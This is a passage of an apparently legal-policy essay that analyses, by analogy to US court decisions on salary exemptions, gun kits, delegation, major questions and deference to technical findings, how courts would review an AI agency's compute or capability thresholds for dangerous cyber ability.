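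Mayfield pointed out that Congress had written salary requirements into other exemptions, including one for baseball players, but not into this one. Elrod replied that this showed only that the exemption itself contains no salary requirement, not that the department lacked the power to add one. If Congress had used a compute threshold elsewhere in an AI act, a developer could make Mayfield's argument against one set by the agency, and the agency could give Elrod's answer.

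But Elrod also said the department could not use a characteristic that had no rational relationship to the statute, or one so different in scope that it effectively replaced the characteristic Congress chose. A proxy goes too far if it "frequently yields different results" from that characteristic. She did not say how often counts as "frequently", and she did not need the limit to decide the case because she thought the link between salary and duties was strong.

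These limits are separate from the requirement that a rule be rational. The Fifth Circuit held in 1966 that a minimum salary was not arbitrary, but Elrod decided that ruling did not settle Mayfield's case, because a rational rule can still exceed an agency's authority. An AI agency with excellent reasons for its threshold would therefore still have to show that the threshold defines "dangerous" and does not replace it.

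Elrod reached her conclusion without relying on Skidmore, but noted that the department would have had a good claim to respect under it because the department's practice had been consistent for more than eighty years, starting immediately after the act passed. A new AI regulator might have the same express power without that history.

### A threshold that displaced the duties test

Two months later, a trial court applied Elrod's limit to the department's next increase. The 2024 rule raised the minimum to $844 a week in July 2024 and was due to raise it to $1,128 in January 2025. The department estimated that about one million employees lost their exemption at the first step and another three million would lose it at the second, although their work had not changed.

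In *State of Texas v. United States Department of Labor* (2024), the Eastern District of Texas held that both increases exceeded the department's authority. The court reviewed decades of the department's reports and found that officials had set the minimum low because they meant it to screen out people who obviously did not qualify. From 1958, they had aimed for a level that no more than about 10% of qualifying employees would fall below, even in the lowest-paid regions and industries.

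The court then compared the share of employees below each salary minimum whose jobs passed the duties test. The share was about 20% at the old minimum of $684, at least a third at $844 by the court's estimate, and 38% at $1,128, or 4.8 million of 12.7 million people. Among those earning between $942 and $1,128, it was 51%. The court concluded that salary had become the real test for millions of people, and that Congress had not allowed this.

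The 38% in this comparison is the share of employees earning below the $1,128 line who pass the duties test, but the court took it to mean that the rule would exclude two of every five employees who pass. The department's figures show that another 25.3 million employees pass the test and earn more than $1,128. The rule would therefore have excluded 4.8 million of the 30.1 million who pass, or about 16%. That still exceeds the 10% ceiling from 1958, and the share would be higher in the low-wage regions the ceiling was meant to protect, so the department might have lost anyway. But the rule exceeded the ceiling by much less than the court believed.

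### Changing the number automatically

The 2024 rule would also have raised the minimum every three years from July 2027, based on a percentile of salaries and without new public comment. The court struck this down too. The exemption directs the department to define its terms "from time to time by regulations" that follow the APA, and the court read this to require active rulemaking each time. It added that Congress had expressly authorized indexing in other statutes. The formula was also unrelated to what people do at work, so employees could lose their exemption even if their duties and pay had not changed.

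The department had argued that ordinary rulemaking was too slow and difficult to keep up with wages. The court replied that agencies must follow the APA's procedures even when they are inconvenient. An AI agency could make a much stronger factual case that it needs to move quickly, but that would not answer the legal objection.

Neither side got a final answer from a higher court. The Fifth Circuit refused to rehear Mayfield's case (Law and the Workplace, *DOL Makes It Official*, 2026), which left Elrod's decision in place. The Labor Department appealed the Texas ruling but stopped defending the 2024 rule after the change of administration. According to the National Law Review, the Fifth Circuit never ruled on the merits. The law firm Ogletree Deakins (2026) reported that the appeals ended in May 2026 and that the department then issued a rule restoring the $684 minimum. Elrod's opinion binds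 federal trial courts in three states, while the Texas ruling binds no other court, although a developer's lawyers would certainly cite it.

### Compute and test scores as proxies

By analogy, an agency with express power to define "dangerous cyber capability" could probably use a proxy, as long as it usually covered the same models as the statutory term. Compute resembles salary in that it tends to correlate with what Congress cared about, but it is not itself an ability, and a model trained with enormous compute might be harmless. A score on hacking tasks is closer to the duties test because completing the tasks is a kind of cyber ability, though the score is a proxy to the extent that the tasks differ from real attacks.

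Much would depend on how a court counted the errors. Suppose a compute threshold catches 30 models, 15 of them harmless, and developers have released 1,000 harmless models in total. The developer would argue that the threshold is wrong about 50% of the models it catches, and the agency would answer that it catches only 1.5% of harmless models. Both figures are correct, and Elrod's word "frequently" does not settle which one matters. The Texas court used the first kind of figure but described it as the second. An agency would do well to publish both when it proposes a threshold and explain why its choice of measure fits the statute.

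What happens to a model above the line also matters. The minimum salary caused trouble because an employer could not claim the exemption for an employee paid less, whatever work the employee did. If an AI agency used compute only to select models for testing, and then released the harmless ones from further duties, it would still answer the statutory question for each of those models. The threshold would be much riskier if compute alone triggered every duty in the act.

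Automatic updating raises a similar problem. An agency might want its compute threshold to fall each year as training becomes more efficient, so that it keeps covering models of the same ability. That formula would track danger more closely than a salary percentile tracks job duties. A rule covering the top tenth of models by score would be weaker, because it would cover some models even if every model were harmless. But if the statute required the agency to set thresholds by regulation, either formula could fail for the first reason the Texas court gave. Taking public comment on the formula before adopting it would not be enough, because the Labor Department had done that too.

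### Gun kits and borderline products

An agency can win without any delegation if the court's own reading of the statute covers the product, as the federal firearms bureau did at the Supreme Court in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025). The Gun Control Act of 1968 covers weapons that fire a projectile with an explosive or that "may readily be converted" to do so, and it expressly includes starter guns. The bureau's 2022 rule treated some kits of gun parts as firearms. The challengers attacked the rule as a whole, arguing that a box of parts is not yet a weapon.

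In an opinion by Justice Neil Gorsuch, seven justices upheld the rule against that challenge without deferring to the bureau. Someone with no experience of one popular kit had used common tools to turn it into a working pistol in 21 minutes. Gorsuch reasoned that people often use the name of a manufactured object for an unfinished version of it, and that a starter gun also takes some work before it can fire a bullet. Because at least some kits plainly qualified, the challenge to the whole rule failed. The Court left harder cases, such as kits that need much more time or skill, for later. It also treated the bureau's long practice of regulating some unfinished gun parts as evidence of what the statute meant.

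An AI agency could use the same approach. If a few models can clearly break into defended networks without help, a developer will struggle to overturn the whole rule just because other models are borderline. Courts would then consider the borderline models one at a time, including the one that scored 52%.

The decision also bears on the model that refuses hacking requests. The agency could present evidence of how much time, skill and money it takes to strip out those refusals, much as the bureau did with the kits. But the invented statute, unlike the Gun Control Act, doesn't refer to conversion, so the agency would have to persuade the judge that a "capability" includes what a model could do after someone had altered it. A judge reading "dangerous cyber capability" would also have no statutory example of how much conversion is acceptable, whereas Gorsuch had the starter gun.

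### Three versions of the invented statute

Suppose first that the act covers models with "dangerous cyber capability, as defined by the Secretary by regulation". The agency then sets the 50% line under a power that Congress expressly gave it, subject to the constitutional limits on how much power Congress can delegate. The developer cannot win by offering a better definition. It could still argue that the line replaces the word "dangerous", but it would need evidence, such as trials in which models scoring between 50% and 60% usually failed against ordinary company networks. This argument would be easier to make if the agency had used only compute. If the agency had made the line move automatically, the developer would have a second argument, based on the words "by regulation".

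In the second version, Congress leaves the term undefined and adds a clause near the end of the act that lets the Secretary issue rules "necessary to carry out this Act". Hickman and Wildermuth would have the judge interpret "dangerous" independently. Merrill's approach would let the judge find that Congress meant the agency to fill in the details, particularly if the act cannot work without a measurable line. Without such a finding, any precise number is legally vulnerable, because it is hard to see how the best reading of "dangerous" could be 50% of a particular set of tasks and not 45% or 55%. A judge might instead hold that the word means something like "able to break into an ordinary company network unaided" and treat the score as evidence of that ability. The agency could then win its case over this model even if the court refused to treat the 50% line as a binding rule.

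Moving the rulemaking clause into the section on dangerous models, even without changing its wording, would make it a hybrid and considerably improve the agency's chances in court.

The third version gives the agency power to enforce the act but no power to make rules. The agency can still publish the 50% figure to tell developers what it will look for, but the figure binds nobody. Each order has to rest on the statute's words, and the court decides what they mean. A model that completed 95% of the tasks and had broken into real networks in testing would probably still fall within the act, just as the simplest gun kits fell within the Gun Control Act. The developer of the 52% model would have a much better chance, because the agency would have to prove that the model was dangerous and could not rely on its score being above 50%.

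## How much of the decision may Congress hand over?

An agency with an express power to define "dangerous cyber capability" is in a strong position, but Congress can't hand it the whole decision about which AI models to restrict. Two doctrines limit what Congress can delegate. Under the nondelegation doctrine, a court strikes down a statute that gives an agency power without enough guidance, which leaves the agency no valid provision to act under. Under the major questions doctrine, a court leaves the statute standing but refuses to read it as granting a power of great economic or political significance unless Congress clearly did so. An agency that loses on this ground keeps its other powers, and Congress can grant the missing one in clearer words.

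### The intelligible-principle test

The Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress, which may not delegate it. But under a test the Supreme Court adopted in 1928, an agency can use discretion in carrying out a law if Congress supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide it. Judges look for the general policy the agency must pursue and the limits of its power. They also ask whether the courts and the public could tell if the agency had followed the law.

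The Supreme Court has struck down only two statutes for handing over too much of the decision, both in 1935. One let the president ban shipments of petroleum products without giving a criterion for when to do so. The other let him approve codes of conduct for entire industries, guided by little more than the aim of reviving the economy. The Court has upheld statutes that let agencies regulate in the "public interest", set "just and reasonable" rates, and set air quality standards at the level "requisite to protect the public health". The air quality law is the closest analogy to a capability threshold because it had the agency choose a number to guard against a harm that Congress had named.

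Congress has to give more guidance when it grants more power. An agency needs hardly any direction to define "country elevators", a term for certain grain stores, but much more when its rule will affect the whole economy. A court would probably expect considerably more guidance from Congress on defining "dangerous cyber capability" if the act keeps every model that meets the definition off the market, even though the definition may look just as technical as one of grain elevators.

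Justice Gorsuch proposed a stricter test in his dissent in *Gundy v. United States* (2019). As *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains, he argued that Congress must make "all the relevant policy decisions" and leave agencies only the details. An act covering models that can shut down a power grid without expert help would have a good chance under that test, and the 50% line would then be a detail. If Congress wrote only "dangerous", the agency would also decide how much danger the country should accept, which is a policy decision. A capability finding about one model is less open to this challenge than the threshold itself, since even in 1935 the Court accepted that officials may determine the facts to which Congress's policy applies.

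### Telephone subsidies without a cap

In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), six Supreme Court justices kept the looser test. A 1996 law makes telecommunications carriers pay into a fund that subsidizes service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Congress set no rate or cap, but told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to collect what is "sufficient", which came to 25.2% of the carriers' projected revenue in early 2022. The six justices rejected the argument of a group called Consumers' Research that a law for raising money must contain a numerical limit.

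Justice Kagan, writing for the majority, answered that a number is neither necessary nor enough. A law that let the FCC collect up to $5 trillion would barely restrain the agency. The word "sufficient" sets both a floor and a ceiling. Someone asked to order sufficient food for five people would not be following instructions by ordering 500 pizzas. Congress had also specified that the money was for affordable services that most households already buy and that are essential to education, health or safety.

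By analogy, a compute figure in an AI act would not by itself save a broad delegation. If Congress let an agency set a compute threshold anywhere above 10²⁰ operations, the agency could still cover almost every modern language model, so the limit would constrain the agency as little as the $5 trillion figure. A description of the harm could guide the agency much better, even without a number.

The decision also helps an agency that has to keep changing its tests. The 1996 law describes universal service as an "evolving level" of service, which the FCC redefines periodically as technology advances. The challengers said this let the FCC rewrite its own mandate. Kagan replied that if Congress had promised a landline in every home, the program would have become obsolete long ago, and that the statutory criteria still bind the FCC whichever service it considers. An AI act could use similar language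 to specify the kind of harm and let the agency change the tests for it.

Gorsuch dissented, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito, so a stricter approach has support but no majority. He also pointed out that the majority had expressly declined to rule on two provisions of the same law that let the FCC fund "advanced" and "additional" services.

Justice Kavanaugh joined the majority but wrote separately that the major questions doctrine and the end of Chevron have already eased many of the concerns about broad delegations. He was more worried about delegations to independent agencies, whose heads the president can't remove at will. The main AI bills propose a regulator inside the Commerce Department, which would normally avoid that objection. A developer challenging a broad AI statute would therefore probably do better with the major questions doctrine than by attacking the delegation itself.

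### From coal plants to tariffs

*West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) was the Supreme Court's first majority opinion to use the name "major questions doctrine". The Clean Air Act calls for power plant standards that reflect the "best system of emission reduction", and the EPA had based its Clean Power Plan partly on companies shifting production from coal to cleaner sources. The Court conceded that such a shift could count as a "system", but still demanded clear congressional authorization because the EPA was claiming a new power under a rarely used provision and entering energy policy, which the Court considered outside the agency's expertise (Mendelson 2024, *Tossing Sand In The Regulatory Gears*). Mendelson objects that this approach counts novelty against an agency even when it faces a new problem. The objection would apply to almost anything an agency did about AI under an older law.

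The major questions doctrine got less support in the Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). A 1977 law lets the president "regulate" the "importation" of foreign goods in an emergency, and President Trump had used it to impose tariffs of at least 10% on imports from all trading partners. Six justices held that the law authorizes no tariffs, but only three, Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett, relied on the doctrine. Roberts stressed that no president had used the law for tariffs in half a century, and that Congress had attached strict limits whenever it delegated tariff powers in other laws.

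Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson reached the same result by ordinary interpretation. Kagan counted 99 combinations of verbs and objects in the provision and found that, apart from the one in dispute, none involved raising revenue. Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito dissented. They thought Congress had authorized the tariffs clearly enough, and that the major questions doctrine does not apply to foreign affairs in any case. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) describes the Court as split into three camps. The doctrine had no majority in this case, but six justices accept some version of it for domestic regulation.

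Gorsuch and Barrett disagree about how explicit Congress has to be. Gorsuch wants Congress to name any major power it gives away. Barrett asks what a reasonable reader would understand from the whole context, including less obvious clues. A Lawfare article describes her approach as a branch of textualism, the method of reading statutes by their words. In *Tallying the Votes from Learning Resources*, published in Notice & Comment, Max Sarinsky counts at least five justices, and possibly eight, on Barrett's side. A majority for her view would help an AI agency. If an act created a testing laboratory, an application procedure and penalties for early release, a judge following Barrett could conclude that Congress meant the agency to block releases, even if no single sentence stated that power.

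### Is the release of a frontier model a major question?

If an agency barred developers from releasing models above its capability threshold without permission, the economic stakes would probably be high enough for the major questions doctrine. The Court has applied the doctrine to a plan to cancel $430 billion of student debt, but also to the Clean Power Plan, where it cited billions of dollars in compliance costs. Delaying the leading models could plausibly cost developers and their customers billions too.

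High stakes alone may not trigger the major questions doctrine, however. Sarinsky concludes that most justices would also require the claimed power to be unprecedented and to transform the agency's role. His count includes the three justices who seem to reject the doctrine altogether, so it is a reasonable guide to results but doesn't show that a majority endorses this test. Only Gorsuch, Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito have suggested that significance alone could trigger the doctrine. Some lower courts have also applied it on that basis, and a developer would normally sue in a lower court first.

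The developer's case is strongest if the agency relies on an old statute. The Center for American Progress describes the models covered by this summer's voluntary federal framework as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones available. If the Commerce Department made that framework compulsory under some general power over trade, a department that controls exports would be deciding, without any instruction from Congress, which software Americans may use. A court could find all three of Sarinsky's conditions met.

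The agency's case is much stronger under a new act that expressly lets it block dangerous models. Its first rule would carry out the job Congress had just given it, so the agency would not be claiming an unprecedented power or changing its role. Brookings' *The Supreme Court’s major questions doctrine and AI regulation* warned that the doctrine could readily be used to obstruct any action on AI by Congress or an agency. That warning is overstated for Congress, since a clear enough statute satisfies the doctrine.

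The agency's legal position could weaken over time. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes a hypothetical licensing act that lets the Commerce Department set and update the "technical conditions" for coverage. The department uses a compute threshold for ten years. Then a new kind of system reaches the same abilities with little compute, and the department adds a capability threshold to cover it. The paper suggests that a court inclined against regulation might see this as a new licensing scheme, based on less objective criteria, that Congress had not clearly authorized.

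The paper dates from 2024, before the tariff decision, which helps both sides of that dispute. A developer could cite Roberts's emphasis on the half-century in which the claimed tariff power went unused, and argue that ten years without a capability threshold show the department never had the power to set one. The department could answer that the 1977 law did not mention tariffs, while its own act expressly requires it to change the conditions, and that it would still be licensing AI models, as before. The department's argument seems better, unless the new threshold covered so many more products that the department was in effect regulating ordinary software.

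The government could also argue that dangerous cyber capabilities fall under national security, where the Court has traditionally accepted broad delegations. Three justices would not apply the major questions doctrine there. Roberts rejected that exception for tariffs, mainly because the Constitution gives Congress alone the power to impose them in peacetime, and he left open whether it covers other foreign-affairs powers. A developer would reply that a rule about an American company selling to American customers is domestic regulation, whatever its purpose. No decision settles whether courts would treat such a rule as domestic regulation or national security.

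A finding about one model raises much less of a problem than the rule that sets the threshold. When the agency tests the 52% model, it is applying that threshold rather than claiming a new power, even if the developer suffers a large loss.

### Outside benchmarks and licensed auditors

An agency may not want to write its own hacking tests, since outside evaluators may have better ones. Private auditors could also examine more models than a small government staff could. The Supreme Court's decisions on private delegation limit how far an agency can rely on these outside groups. None of those decisions concerns a benchmark, so they apply to AI only by analogy.

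In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Court struck down a law that let certain coal producers set maximum hours and minimum wages for the rest of their industry. It objected to giving this power to private parties whose interests often conflicted with those of the people they would govern. Four years later, the Court upheld a replacement law under which boards of coal companies proposed minimum prices and a government agency approved, rejected or changed them.

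The Supreme Court applied the same distinction to the private nonprofit company that helps run the telephone fund. The company estimates the fund's expenses and adds up the carriers' revenue forecasts, and the FCC uses these figures to set the rate. The FCC appoints the company's board, approves its budget and reviews its decisions afresh on appeal. If a rule is unclear, the company must ask the FCC what it means. The challengers objected that the FCC almost always accepts the company's figures. Kagan answered that it doesn't matter how often an agency rejects private advice, as long as the advice can't take effect without the agency's approval.

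An agency could therefore probably adopt a specific version of an outside benchmark, as long as it issued the threshold as its own rule after the usual public comment.

A rule that automatically adopts future editions of a benchmark, however, is hard to reconcile with the requirement of agency approval. Suppose the rule refers to "the current edition" of a 200-task benchmark, and the 52% model has solved 104 of the tasks. The evaluator then replaces 40 tasks, 30 of which the model had solved, with 40 harder ones, of which it solves 10. The model's score falls to 84, or 42%, and the act no longer covers it, although the model is the same and the agency has decided nothing. The evaluator could also bring another model under the act by changing the tasks. The Office of the Federal Register's regulations also limit a rule that incorporates an outside publication to the edition approved, so in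 practice the agency would have to adopt each new edition itself.

Approval by silence would be risky too. The FCC's rate counts as approved 14 days after the public notice, but by then the FCC has already reviewed the figures and set the rate. An AI agency that let a new benchmark take effect after 14 days without reviewing it could not rely on that precedent.

Whether Congress may rely on auditors, including licensed verifiers like those the FRONTIER Act proposes, depends largely on who makes the final decision. An auditor could run the agency's test under the agency's rules and report that a model solved 104 tasks, leaving the agency to issue the capability finding. The agency should decide in advance how many attempts and which tools to allow. If the auditor's verdict bound the developer and the agency could not change it, the arrangement would look more like the 1936 coal law, particularly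 if a rival developer owned or funded the auditor. Justice Jackson doubts that the Constitution contains a separate rule against private delegation, but no other justice joined her opinion.

### The cost of narrow and broad wording

Suppose developers discover a technique that produces dangerous hacking ability with a hundredth of the usual training compute. If the act lets the agency change only the number of operations in the threshold, the agency could lower it from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴. That would cover the new models, but also many harmless ones trained by older methods. The agency could not switch to a threshold based on test scores, even if that worked much better.

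A power to set "technical conditions" would allow the switch but risk the major questions challenge described above. A still broader act might cover any model that the Secretary considers an "unacceptable risk". Those words would cover any technique, but they don't specify which risks count or how much risk is too much. A court would be more likely to narrow such an act than to strike it down, because judges try to read statutes so that they remain constitutional. It might hold, for example, that "risk" covers only the cyber and biological dangers mentioned elsewhere in the act. The agency would then lose much of the flexibility that Congress meant to give it.

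Kagan argued in her dissent in *West Virginia* that Congress wrote the Clean Air Act broadly because it knew that new circumstances and scientific developments would otherwise soon make the act obsolete.

The conflict is less severe if Congress specifies the harm and the agency's powers, and leaves only the method of measurement open. The telephone law worked in much this way, with fixed criteria and changing services. An agency with such an act could respond to the low-compute technique by changing its test, but it could not respond to a kind of danger Congress had not named. If the act covered only cyber capability, for example, no choice of benchmark would let the agency regulate a model that was poor at hacking but very good at manipulating voters.

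## How closely do courts check the agency's technical findings?

An agency with valid power to define "dangerous cyber capability" must still show that its 50% line and its finding about the 52% model are sound. Judges review such decisions with restraint, because Congress gave the choice to the agency and judges are not experts on hacking tests. They still overturn some, usually because the agency relied on an unsuitable test or left a serious objection unanswered. As Bolinder (2026) argues, a court should reach these questions only after it has decided how far the agency's authority extends.

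None of the court decisions below concerned an AI model, so all of them apply by analogy.

### The State Farm test

The usual form of arbitrary-and-capricious review comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm Mut. Auto. Ins. Co.* (1983). Federal car-safety regulators had required new cars to have airbags or automatic seatbelts, then dropped the requirement before it took effect. They reasoned that most manufacturers would install belts that drivers could detach, so the rule might save few lives. The Court found this inadequate because the agency never explained why it had not considered requiring airbags instead. The Court also held that dropping a safety standard gets the same review as issuing one, so a later administration would need good reasons to abolish an AI threshold.

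Under the test, which Pierce (2026) quotes at length, the agency must examine the relevant data and show a rational connection between the facts it found and the choice it made. A court will normally find a decision arbitrary on any of four grounds:

- The agency relied on a factor that Congress did not want it to consider. An AI agency would do this if it set the line at 50% to protect a favored developer from a rival.
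- It entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem, such as whether the answers to its tasks were already online.
- Its explanation runs counter to the evidence. It might assert that the tasks predict real break-ins when its own trials found no such link.
- The decision is so implausible that neither expertise nor an honest difference of view could account for it.

The last ground rarely decides a case. Developers would mostly argue the middle two, which concern gaps in the agency's reasoning and do not require the judge to choose between experts.

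Under *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), courts also judge the agency's decision only on the reasons it gave at the time, so government lawyers can't defend a technical judgment with a better explanation developed later. If the agency never explained why it chose 50%, a convincing study that appears after the developer sues will not help.

Substantial evidence is a narrower test, because it concerns only the factual support for a finding. In a 1984 opinion by then-Judge Antonin Scalia, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, concluded that it demands no more factual support than arbitrary-and-capricious review does. The main difference is that after a formal hearing, the evidence must come from the record of that hearing. The Supreme Court has described the amount required as more than a scintilla, which isn't much. The model's 104 solved tasks are therefore easily substantial evidence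 that it solved more than half of 200. But the agency could still lose under State Farm, because it can't use the count to answer an objection that the tasks measure the wrong thing.

### Deference on uncertain science

The strongest precedent for judicial restraint is *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that nuclear waste, once sealed in permanent storage, would release nothing harmful. Nobody could check this assumption because no permanent storage site existed. The Supreme Court upheld it without dissent, noting that the commission had openly discussed the uncertainty. The Court held that judges must generally be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science", as opposed to simple findings of fact.

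A court would probably defer heavily to the agency's judgment that a model that scores above half on the test could break into a company's network, because that is a prediction at the frontiers of science. It would probably check ordinary facts more closely, such as how many tasks the model solved and whether the testers followed the rule.

*Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976) concerns how much proof an agency needs before it acts. The EPA had limited lead in gasoline under a law that let it regulate additives that "will endanger" public health, although scientists disagreed about how much harm lead from car exhaust did. The D.C. Circuit narrowly upheld the limits. It reasoned that danger depends on both the probability and severity of a harm, so a fairly small chance of a grave harm can be enough. It added that a precautionary law would be useless if the agency had to wait for proof. An AI agency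 would make the same arguments about a model that might be able to shut down a power grid.

But *Ethyl* was partly a decision about the meaning of "endanger", which judges now decide for themselves. A recent case suggests that its reasoning still holds. In *Chamber of Commerce v. EPA*, decided in August, the D.C. Circuit (2026) upheld the EPA's listing of two long-lasting industrial chemicals, PFOA and PFOS, as hazardous substances. The statute covers substances that "may present substantial danger" when released. Seven industry groups argued that the EPA had to find that danger *would* follow. The judges read the statute without deferring to the agency and rejected that argument, citing *Ethyl* for the point that scientists deal in probabilities. They added that requiring certainty would have paralyzed the law.

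The industry groups also warned that the EPA could now list table salt. The court answered that the phrase "substantial danger" limits what the agency can list, because the risk must be "both serious and real, not hypothesized." It did not need to decide exactly where that limit lies, since the groups did not dispute that these two chemicals qualified. The EPA had cited dozens of studies of the chemicals' health effects.

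An AI agency would rarely have a record like that after a few weeks of testing. The invented statute also lacks the word "may". The developer could therefore argue that a model must have a dangerous ability now, and the agency could reply that a "capability" is by definition something a model could do, even if no one has used it to do harm.

### How far does Seven County reach?

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) contains the most forceful recent language on deference. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to report on the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. A transport board had written more than 3,600 pages on an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah. The D.C. Circuit canceled the approval because the board had not fully analyzed the extra drilling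 and refining the railway might cause. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for five justices, told courts to give such reports "substantial deference" and not to micromanage choices within "a broad zone of reasonableness."

Kavanaugh also explained how this fits with Loper Bright. NEPA calls for a "detailed" report. A court decides what "detailed" means, but whether a particular report has enough detail is mostly a factual matter for the agency. An agency that regulates AI could likewise argue that it should decide how many tests a finding needs.

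The developer would answer that Seven County is a case about NEPA. Kavanaugh relied heavily on the fact that NEPA, unlike the Clean Air Act, only requires a report and doesn't limit the agency's final decision. He added in a footnote that a company can ordinarily challenge an agency's refusal of its project under the APA, and that NEPA doesn't change how courts review that refusal. A capability finding imposes duties on a developer, so it resembles a refusal more than a report. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) takes the narrow view that the extra deference fits claims based on NEPA alone, and that ordinary APA review should apply where a flaw affects the agency's duties under another statute.

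Glicksman (2025), in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, argues that the current Court's dislike of NEPA outweighed its suspicion of agencies in that case. If he is right, an agency that restricts a company shouldn't expect the same deference.

One passage in *Seven County* is harder to limit to NEPA cases. Kavanaugh described the rule from *Baltimore Gas*, that judges should be most deferential to predictive and scientific judgments, as "black-letter administrative law", meaning that it is settled and general. Even the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which often opposes regulators, concludes in *Seven County v. Eagle County* (2025) that such deference may still be in full force, "for better or worse". Schiff and Yates (2025), in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, expect courts to apply the *State Farm* test both inside and outside NEPA, and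 to defer further where an agency's choice involves prediction or science.

Lower courts have followed Seven County closely. WilmerHale's *One Year After Seven County* (2026) examined 44 rulings that applied the decision and found that agencies won more than 80%. Almost all were NEPA cases, but the Ninth Circuit has also cited Seven County when reviewing protected habitat under the Endangered Species Act. ACOEL, an association of environmental lawyers, reported that appeals courts had so far been unreceptive to narrow readings of the decision. Global ELR's *One Year After Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2026) describes a pipeline case in which the D.C. Circuit accepted that the energy regulator could perhaps have been clearer about an assumption, but deferred because the assumption rested on predictive or scientific judgment.

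In July, a court upheld a passenger forecast by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had approved a longer runway at a small airport in Connecticut. The FAA predicted that passenger numbers would rise from about 350,000 in 2022 to over 1.2 million in 2031 with or without the extension, and that the longer runway would only put more people on each flight. Opponents thought it would attract more airlines and passengers, and pointed to the airport's own older forecasts. Those forecasts had predicted at most 114,000 passengers for 2022, so the FAA had good reason to use newer data. Katsas (2026), in *Save the Sound, Inc. v. Federal Aviation Administration*, wrote that courts may "rarely if ever" override an agency's technical calculations in its own field, even if a professional economist could dispute them.

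Besides Seven County, Judge Katsas cited earlier opinions in which Ruth Bader Ginsburg, Clarence Thomas, John Roberts and Brett Kavanaugh, all then on the D.C. Circuit, had deferred to agencies on technical matters, in some cases under other statutes. So an AI agency could defend the calculations behind its threshold without Seven County, but would need it more if a developer complained that the agency should have run more tests or written a longer explanation.

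Agencies still lose when they skip a basic step. A Foley Hoag lawyer wrote on Mondaq that a trial court canceled a Forest Service plan because the service had judged how protective the plan was before deciding where its temporary roads would go. The lawyer doubted that the ruling would survive an appeal. An AI agency would take a similar risk if it made a finding about a model before the developer had decided which tools and safeguards to release it with.

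### Why 9 and not 10?

*Kentucky v. EPA*, a case about soot, is the best recent guide to how a court would treat the 50% line. In 2024 the EPA lowered the annual limit for fine particles in the air from 12 micrograms per cubic meter to 9. Industry groups and several states sued, arguing among other things that the evidence supported a limit of 10. In June, the D.C. Circuit (2026) upheld the limit of 9.

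Fine particles do some harm at any concentration above zero, so science alone can't determine where the limit should be. It presumably can't set a threshold for an AI's hacking ability either. The Clean Air Act leaves the limit to the "judgment" of the EPA's head, who must protect public health with an adequate margin of safety. The court treated this as a delegation it had to respect under Loper Bright, and asked only whether the agency had considered the relevant factors and reasonably explained its conclusion.

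The EPA explained that it set the limit at 9 micrograms because the lowest average concentration in the main American studies linking particles to illness and death was 9.3. It wanted people in the most polluted places to breathe cleaner air than the air in those studies. Its scientific advisers had all agreed that 12 was too high. Most recommended 8 to 10, and a minority recommended 10 to 11. The judges acknowledged that the record could support other figures, but the EPA did not have to prove that 9 was better than 10.

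An AI agency could use the same reasoning if it had comparable evidence. Suppose it tested 12 models against realistic company networks, and the weakest model that broke in without help had scored 53% on the hacking tasks. A 50% threshold would then be just below the lowest level at which danger had been demonstrated, as the soot limit was. The analogy is imperfect because the EPA could draw on decades of research and a committee of outside scientists that Congress required it to consult.

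The soot case also involved a change of method. In 2020 the previous head of the EPA kept the limit at 12 after finding that the concentrations in the main studies averaged 13.5. His successor looked at the lowest concentration instead and gave weight to newer studies that used computer models to estimate exposure. The court accepted the switch because the agency had acknowledged it and given reasons, including new evidence and the advisers' unanimous view that the old limit was too high.

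After the Trump administration took over the case, the EPA joined the challengers in November 2025 and asked the court to cancel its own rule. The judges refused because they found its arguments about authority and cost wrong, regardless of who made them. An AI agency that changed its mind about a threshold might likewise need a new rulemaking to remove it.

The decision also allows the EPA to revise a limit between its five-year reviews without repeating a full review of the science. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *PM2.5 NAAQS Quick Take* (2026) notes that this lets the agency respond faster to new evidence. The ruling depends on the wording of the Clean Air Act, so an AI agency could rely on it only if its own statute were similarly worded. A petition published by the Kentucky Attorney General seeks Supreme Court review of the shortened process but does not contest the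 science behind the figure of 9.

Deference can also favor looser rules. According to ELR's *Clean Air Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), the D.C. Circuit in July let the EPA give steel mills more time to meet emission standards because the agency had reasonably explained that the original deadlines were technologically infeasible. A court would probably also defer to an AI agency that raised its capability threshold to 60% and explained why.

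### When the test doesn't fit

A developer challenging the test itself would start with *Columbia Falls Aluminum v. EPA* (1998). Aluminum smelters produce a toxic waste called spent potliner, which the EPA required companies to treat before burying it. The agency checked the treatment with a laboratory test that measured how much toxic material an acidic liquid drew out of the waste. But the landfill that took the treated waste was highly alkaline, and far more arsenic and fluoride leaked out there than the test had predicted. The EPA knew this but kept using the test, and the D.C. Circuit struck down the treatment standard because the test bore no rational relationship to the conditions it was supposed to represent.

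A set of hacking tasks could fail in the same way. To show that, the developer would need evidence from outside the test, such as data showing that models scoring between 50% and 60% almost never get into a defended network. An argument that competition puzzles look artificial would be much weaker. The companies in Columbia Falls had measurements from an actual landfill, and the agency had no good answer to them.

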